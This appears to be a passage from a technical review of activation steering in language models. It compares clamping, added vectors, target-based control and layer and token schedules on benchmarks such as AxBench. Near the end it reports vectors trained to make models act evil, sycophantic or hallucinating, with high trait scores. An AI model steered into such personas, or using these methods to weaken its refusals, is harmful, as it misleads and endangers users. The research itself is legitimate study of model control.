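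The formulas fit the first reason better. Since f is never negative, clamping at 8 never pushes harder than adding 8, and it pushes less at tokens where the tower feature is already active. If Louapre used the encoder's value for f, the improvement must have come from gentler steering at those tokens. The clamp also doesn't directly control later layers, where suppression could still happen. Louapre says the suppression idea needs further investigation.

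Louapre also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 1 to 0.5. A mild penalty on tokens that had already appeared reduced repetition. Together, these changes improved fluency and instruction following without reducing references to the tower. So part of the damage at a given coefficient comes from the sampling settings, and a developer who changes them may have to find the best coefficient again.

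Louapre also tested whether one feature was too few, which was Templeton and colleagues' explanation for needing such high values. The earlier search had found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower in various layers. Louapre ran an automatic search for the best combination of strengths, first for two of these features and then for eight. This improved the overall score only marginally, and the model mentioned the tower slightly less often. The features may have duplicated one another, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores it relied on were very noisy. About 20% of prompts still led to a zero on at least one measure, and the system prompt remained clearly better.

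### In AxBench, adding worked better than clamping

Louapre borrowed the three measures from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test that reached the opposite conclusion about clamping. It compared steering and prompting methods at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table gives the average overall scores, out of 2.

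| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference of means, adding | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature, adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder feature, clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

Averaged over the four columns, features scored 0.165 with adding and about 0.093 with clamping. A prompt scored 0.894.

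It is surprising that clamping did so much worse. The instructions had nothing to do with the concepts, so most features should have been inactive at most tokens, and the two methods are identical where f is 0. Unless the judge's ratings were very noisy, the clamped pushes must have differed from the added ones in some way.

One possible explanation for clamping's weaker results is error in f, the encoder's value for the feature. Adding requires only the direction d, but clamping also depends on f. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use autoencoders from the base model, the version before instruction training, because none existed for the version they steered, so f may have been less accurate. That would fit the table, where clamping did much worse than adding in the 2B model but almost as well at layer 31 of the 9B model.

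The paper's formula may also point to a problem, because it calculates f as a plain weighted sum of the activation, without adding the encoder's constant or setting low values to zero. This could be shorthand, but if the code did the same, an inactive feature would have had a nonzero value, and even a clamp at zero would have pushed the activation. Wu and colleagues did notice that small clamped values, oddly, changed the answers in much the same way as large ones, with more of the concept and less attention to the instruction.

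Ordinary clamping lowers the feature wherever its natural value is above c. Wu and colleagues tried a version that only raised it, and the average score was 0.090, practically the same as before. This makes it less likely that lowering the feature explains the earlier score.

The length of the answers might matter too. Clamping differs from correctly applied adding only after the concept has appeared in the text. Louapre allowed 512 tokens, which leaves far more room for repeated mentions of the Eiffel Tower than the 128 tokens in AxBench. Louapre also tested only one concept in one model, so the advantage of clamping may not extend to other concepts or models.

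### Better labels raised the scores

Features in both AxBench rows probably also scored low because many of them did not have the effects their labels described. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model had described each feature from the texts that activated it. Wu and colleagues point out that these descriptions often capture particular words but miss broader ideas, and that poor labels explain at least part of the low scores. If a label is wrong, the judge looks for a concept that the feature never controlled.

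Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They matched features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches, up to 50 per site. A feature active on posts tagged "baseball", and on few others, got the label "baseball". They then clamped these features and scored the answers in nearly the same way as AxBench.

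On several of the sites, clamping scored about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. In AxBench, LoRA had averaged 0.59 on the 9B model, several times the score of any autoencoder feature. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamped 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were low again, so clamping itself can't explain AxBench's poor results for features.

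They also describe choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength independently for every concept, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The selection of features matters more. It favoured simple topics and features that already showed signs of influencing the output, so the scores describe the best features rather than typical ones.

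Prompting still did better overall. Its lead in getting the concept to appear had almost vanished, so most of its remaining advantage must have come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see it as more useful for research than for products.

AxBench also reports that stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well with every method. As steering strength increased in the earlier layers, the concept became stronger in the answers and then weaker, but in the later layers it kept getting stronger across most of the range. The choice of layer can therefore affect whether extra steering strengthens or weakens the concept, as well as by how much.

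### A usable range, with side effects

Golden Gate Claude showed that clamping a feature could change a model's answers, but it didn't show what else clamping changed. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured these other effects for 29 features related to social bias and politics in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper describes its method as adding a constant along the feature's direction, but for details it refers to the earlier paper, which used clamping.

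They varied the strength from −20 to 20 and tracked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range. If these numbers are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the earlier paper, the tenfold clamp on the bridge feature was twice the limit for these features. In that case, a model can evidently still hold an entertaining conversation at a strength that would make it noticeably worse at exam questions.

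A shared range is convenient because a developer could start with the same limits for every feature, but the developer can't tell from the range what a feature does within it. Some features had the expected effect. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. A feature for left-wing ideology reduced the choice of those answers by 47%.

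Other features changed something else more than their supposed target. Steering a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

The researchers trace this to how features get their labels. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, but raising the feature may not make the model write or choose accordingly. Similarly, Frising and Balcells found that directions that detected a personality trait well did not always control it. Raising a feature can even have the opposite effect from the one its label suggests, as when raising the feature for awareness of gender bias made the model's answers more biased.

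Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives were more promising. Raising either one tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the feature for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers per question, so they show little about tone or style in longer text. Anthropic also ran a small comparison of features and prompts on immigration and abortion. The prompts were about as effective as the features at shifting the intended answers, and about as likely to shift other answers too.

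## Aiming at a number: methods that try to make the control linear or reach a set target

With the methods described so far, a developer has to measure what each coefficient does before choosing a setting. Some newer methods try to reduce that work. One aims to make the trait increase linearly with the coefficient. It could make answers much simpler or more complex, and much less or more formal, though the simplest answers were less accurate. Another lets the user set target scores and adjusts the activations towards them. Among answers that had missed the target before, it reached the exact target in 7% to 31%, more often than a prompt that stated the scores. Other researchers vary the steering strength between layers or tokens. This often balances control and quality better, but they have rarely tested intermediate levels.

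### Running the same text through two versions of a model

An ordinary steering vector for formality can also capture other differences, such as topic. If the formal examples are legal letters and the informal ones are chats about football, the difference between their average activations also reflects the difference between law and football. Researchers can avoid this by using pairs of texts that say the same thing in two styles, but such pairs take a lot of work to write.

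Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, keep the content constant in another way. They train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on formal texts and another on informal texts. The training rewards activations that resemble those for other texts in the same style and differ from those for the opposite style. They then run each formal text through the model with and without the formal adapter and subtract:

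d = mean(activations with the adapter) − mean(activations without it)

Both runs use the same words, which cancels much of the topic's effect. The researchers do the same with the informal texts, but reverse the sign of those differences so that all of the differences point towards formality.

To combine the differences, the researchers keep only the eight directions that capture the most variation and take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. A few unusual texts shift this median less than they would shift a mean. The researchers then rescale the median to length 1, multiply it by α and add it at six layers of the model.

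The adapter mattered far less than averaging the activations over all tokens. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at 2.77 out of 10 when the researchers steered towards simplicity and 8.42 when they steered towards complexity. Without the comparison between the two versions of the model, the scores were 2.85 and 7.90. When the researchers used only the last token, the scores were 4.73 and 4.26, so the answers steered towards simplicity were rated slightly harder than those steered towards complexity.

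### How far the response is linear

Wang and colleagues varied α from about −40 to 40 for complexity and formality. They describe both responses as approximately linear, with relevance and fluency falling only at extreme settings. They plot the curves but give no R² or other measure of linearity. Blas and colleagues' evidence for personality was stronger because they fitted lines to 130 curves.

The scores suggest that one straight line doesn't fit the whole range. The judge's instructions set 5 as the formality of the model's standard output. Steering raised formality by 3.61 points, to 8.61, and lowered it by 2.78, to 2.22. For complexity in Qwen, the unsteered score was probably about 4.9, judging by a rival method that hardly changed the answers. Steering raised this by about 3.5 points and lowered it by about 2.1. Unless the researchers used larger coefficients in one direction, each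 unit of the coefficient must change the score less on the informal and simple sides. One reason may be that a scale from 1 to 10 has less room below 5 than above it.

The printed examples also suggest that changing the setting has little effect in the middle of the range, though this is weak evidence because it comes from a single question. The question asks why two-legged robots keep their knees bent. The answers at −10 and 10 are similar numbered lists, which differ mainly in a few contractions and a closing exclamation mark. At −25 the model writes that people bend their legs "to feel comfy and strong".

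An automatic classifier barely distinguished Causal-Steer's formal answers from those of a weaker method. It gave them average probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96 of being formal, both close to its maximum. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same two sets differed widely, at 8.61 and 6.38.

Causal-Steer had a much wider range than a method that mixes the weights of two fine-tuned models. The mixing method worked only for settings from 0 to 1, which span the styles of its two training sets, and its text collapsed at −1 and 2.

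### Simple answers lost accuracy

The table shows GPT-4.1's ratings, out of 10, when the researchers steered towards each end of the complexity scale.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, complex | Qwen2.5-7B, simple | Llama 3.1 8B, complex | Llama 3.1 8B, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 8.42 | 2.77 | 7.22 | 1.92 |
| Accuracy | 8.59 | 6.85 | 7.44 | 4.06 |
| Relevance | 9.75 | 9.29 | 9.53 | 6.88 |
| Fluency | 8.35 | 8.41 | 8.34 | 6.58 |

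The rival method that hardly changed the answers scored about 8.5 for accuracy in Qwen and 6.8 in Llama. Compared with those scores, steering towards complexity did not lower accuracy, while steering towards simplicity lowered it by about 1.7 points in Qwen and 2.7 in Llama.

Some loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid, because simple explanations leave things out. But Llama's simple answers also became less relevant and less fluent, which suggests that the steering was too strong. A vector built only from simple texts gave Llama a difficulty of 2.16 and an accuracy of 5.18. The two vectors are not identical, but the comparison suggests that reducing difficulty by the last quarter of a point may have lowered Llama's accuracy by about a point.

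Wang and colleagues argue that prompts offer only coarse categories such as "beginner" and "expert". But their results for complexity and formality don't include a comparison with prompting, so they don't show whether nine or ten well-chosen descriptions would have worked as well.

### Setting a target instead of a coefficient

*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pre-Control, a method that lets the user request a score, such as a formality of 7 out of 10, without having to find the coefficient that produces it. As the model writes, Pre-Control estimates the score the finished text will get and adjusts the activation to bring that score closer to the target.

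This requires scoring a text before it is finished, so the researchers train a small neural network, called a value function, to predict the final score from the activation at a single token. The training scores come from ArmoRM, a model that rates answers. At each token, the value function learns partly from the final score and partly from its own predictions at later tokens.

Let V(h) be the predicted score and τ the target, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At each token, Pre-Control changes the activation at the last layer to reduce the squared error:

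h ← h − α∇(V(h) − τ)²

This is the same as adding −2α(V(h) − τ)∇V(h), where ∇V(h) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and V(h) = 0.2h₁ + 0.1h₂. The predicted score is 0.5, or 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The user wants a 3, so τ is 0.75. The gradient of V is (0.2, 0.1), and with α = 1 the update adds

−2 × (0.5 − 0.75) × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.05)

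The activation becomes (2.1, 1.05) and the predicted score rises to 0.525. This update closes a tenth of the gap to the target, and the next closes a tenth of what remains. If the predicted score had been 0.9, the formula would have moved the activation in the opposite direction.

The target τ sets the level of the trait, and α, unlike an ordinary steering coefficient, only sets how quickly the prediction approaches that target. In the example, an α of 10 would reach the target in one step, and anything above 20 would overshoot by more with each step. Pre-Control repeats the update until the prediction is very close to the target. In a test of step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0%.

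### How often Pre-Control reached the exact target

The researchers tested Pre-Control on two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini. Each target was a set of five scores from 0 to 4. The scores covered helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity for general questions, and qualities such as style and readability for programming questions. An answer succeeded only if all five scores matched the target. The researchers left out answers that already matched without any control.

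For comparison, they also tested three other steering methods and a prompt that gave the target scores and defined the scale and the five qualities. The table gives success rates in per cent, followed by the average distance from the target, where distance is the sum of the errors in all five scores.

| Target and model | Prompt | Best other steering | Pre-Control | Distance without control | Distance with Pre-Control |
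|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, Llama | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| General 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, Phi | 5.2 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| General 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, Llama | 2.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| General 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, Phi | 5.2 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 2.76 | 2.46 |
| Code, all 3, Llama | 6.8 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Code, all 3, Phi | 9.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 | 1.57 | 1.42 |
| Code, all 2, Llama | 6.1 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
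| Code, all 2, Phi | 2.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 3.65 | 2.80 |

Pre-Control had the highest success rate in all eight cases. The percentages are low, but success requires all five scores to be right. If each score independently had a 60% chance of being right, all five would be right only 8% of the time.

However, the average distance from the target often barely changed. For the first target in Llama, it fell by only 0.03. If the distances use whole-number scores, each new exact match removed at least one point of error, so the 8% of answers that became exact would alone have lowered the average by at least 0.08. The other answers must then have moved slightly further from the target on average. A user would get more exact matches, but most answers would be no closer to the request.

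Zhang, Ye and colleagues claim improvements of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline. That number matches the ratio between Pre-Control and the prompt for Llama's code answers with all scores at 2. The best competing method reached 16.7% in that case, and Pre-Control's result was about 1.8 times as high. Pre-Control's largest advantage over the best competitor across the eight cases was 2.7 times.

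Success also depended heavily on the target. The eight cases in the table use combinations of scores that are common in the data. On four less common combinations in the appendix, Pre-Control succeeded only 1.8% to 2.8% of the time, still more often than any other method. One of these targets was code scores of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 for Phi.

ArmoRM provided the scores for training the value function and also graded the final answers. Pre-Control was therefore trained on the grader's scale, while the prompted model had no information about what ArmoRM would score as a 3. The poor results from numerical prompts are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' slider experiment, where numbers also had a weak effect. But Pre-Control's advantage might be smaller with a different grader or human readers.

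The paper's motivating example is an email that should be slightly formal for a colleague and highly formal for an executive, but its experiments don't measure formality. Most of the scores rate an answer's quality, and few users would ask for less than the maximum of 4 for correctness. Verbosity is the closest to a trait that people want to adjust. In one example, Pre-Control turned a long itemised explanation of a data centre's backup power into a short paragraph, lowering verbosity from 3 to 2 as requested.

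Correcting every token also takes time. On the general questions, Llama needed about four and a half times as much computing time with Pre-Control as without it.

### Separate settings for direction and length

A simpler approach is to keep the steering vector but change what the coefficient controls. Adding a vector both turns an activation towards the trait and changes its length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and starts at a right angle to the steering direction:

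| α | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle turned | 0° | 27° | 45° | 56° | 63° |
| New length | 10 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

The first five units of α turn the activation by 27°, and the last five by only 7°. If a trait depends mainly on direction, this is another reason the response to a fixed coefficient is not linear.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tests that assumption on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity almost as well after the researchers rescaled all activations to the same length. Classifiers that used only the length did little better than chance.

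These findings support methods that rotate the activation without changing its length. *Spherical Steering*, for example, reports that rotation improves on adding a vector by about 10% on three multiple-choice tests. Its method also adjusts the strength according to how uncertain the model is about the input.

Keeping the length fixed can do harm when steering is strong, though. One can write a control with separate settings for direction and length as

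h ← β‖h‖ · (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here v̂ is the unit vector in the steering direction, and u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v̂. The setting γ is the cosine between the steered activation and v̂, and β multiplies the original length. With β = 1, the activation only rotates.

At γ = 0.7, an angle of about 46°, the models predicted ordinary text best when β was 1.2, which made the activation 20% longer. When steering was weak (low γ), the activation's length had little effect on text quality, and a slightly shorter activation tended to improve steering. The researchers suggest that a longer activation can hold both the added concept and the rest of the context. Another possible reason is that the later layers' outputs turn a long activation less than a short one.

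The same paper finds that activation lengths within the middle layers of Llama and Qwen typically varied by 10% to 15%, but by much more in Gemma. Scaling a coefficient by the average length is therefore less dependable in Gemma. The tests of γ and β used benchmark scores instead of ratings of intensity, so we don't know whether readers would perceive equal steps in the angle as equal steps in sentiment.

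### Correcting errors from layer to layer

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a method engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. They treat the model's layers as successive moments. At each layer k, they calculate the gap r(k) between the average activation for texts with the desired property and the average for the texts they are steering.

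Ordinary steering corrects in proportion to this gap, which tends to leave some of it open. Suppose the correction halves the gap at each layer, but the model's own computation then adds 1. A gap of 2 shrinks to 1 and returns to 2, and the same thing happens at the next layer. Nguyen and colleagues add two terms:

u(k) = P · r(k) + I · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + D · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

Here u(k) is the vector they add at layer k, and P, I and D are constants. The sum of past gaps keeps growing while the gap is positive, until it cancels the steady disturbance. This can make the correction overshoot, so the last term slows the correction when the gap is closing quickly.

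The researchers calculate the vectors in advance, using feedback only from averages over training texts, so nothing checks the answer the model is writing. In Llama 3 8B, steering with all three terms reduced the share of toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.72%, while the best version with only the proportional term reached 1.21%. Both results have an uncertainty of 0.4 to 0.5 points over ten runs, so the advantage is less certain than the averages suggest.

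Nguyen and colleagues tested graded control on pictures. As they raised the strength from 0 to 1 in FLUX, an image generator, a "cyberpunk" or "steampunk" look became steadily stronger, but the pictures matched their captions less well. Their toxicity experiment tried to remove toxicity as fully as possible rather than make a text a little less hostile.

### Steering only the start of an answer

A developer can also vary the strength over the course of a text. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer only one or a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. The effect can continue after steering stops because the first words influence the later ones. In one example, steering a single token made a model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

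They tested this on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, with a smaller loss of accuracy on knowledge or maths questions. On OLMo 3 7B, they also tried schedules that gradually reduced the strength or adapted it during generation. These sometimes gave stronger control but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy. Prompting did well on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks most relevant to tone.

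Blas and colleagues, by contrast, got the strongest personality traits by adding the vector at every token. Both results can hold, because Zhu and Zhu were looking for a good balance between control and accuracy. They too found that five tokens generally gave stronger control than one, with some loss of accuracy.

The number of steered tokens could therefore serve as a second way to set the strength. Zhu and Zhu calculate how to replace weak steering at many tokens with stronger steering at one. Their formula uses attention, the step in which a model takes information from earlier tokens:

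strength at one token = strength at each token × (attention to all steered tokens / attention to that one)

If a model attended equally to 128 tokens, a push of 0.1 at each would correspond to a push of 12.8 at one. The formula matches the output of a single attention step but doesn't guarantee the same text. For additive steering, Zhu and Zhu chose from four strengths, each ten times the last. Those strengths are too far apart to show whether a short push can set fine levels of politeness.

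### Imitating what a prompt does

None of these schedules looks much like the effect of a prompt, which, as Heyman and Vandeputte found, varies sharply from token to token. They tried to reproduce this pattern by giving each token its own coefficient:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The push each token gets depends on its current activation h, through the weights w and the constant b. A token gets no push if w · h + b is negative, and α still sets the overall strength. Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and v to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the model had when an instruction worked.

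The table shows average scores out of 100 for three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) at a coherence of 80, with steering at one layer.

| Vector and coefficient | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, constant | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, varying by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

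Letting the coefficient vary improved on the trained constant vector by about 10 to 12 points. In the two Llama models, training the vector made a larger difference.

When the researchers steered every layer, the advantage over a trained constant vector almost disappeared. The model itself may redistribute a constant vector's effect. In the layer where the researchers applied it, a constant vector left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but in later layers the activations came closer. Varying the coefficient in every layer imitated the prompted activations most accurately. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, it brought the activations from layer 10 onwards closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

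This version also beat prompting on AxBench, where earlier steering methods had done much worse. On the layer-20 concepts, it scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting in Gemma-2-2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B. However, the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. The method was less successful with formatting instructions, some of which were too complex to imitate with a single direction.

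Training could also support graded control, because Heyman and Vandeputte set α to the judge's score for each answer, from 0 to 1, so a higher α should correspond to a stronger trait. For the persona traits, though, they discarded answers that scored below 0.5 before training on positive examples. A setting for "slightly sycophantic" would therefore lie outside the range of the training examples.
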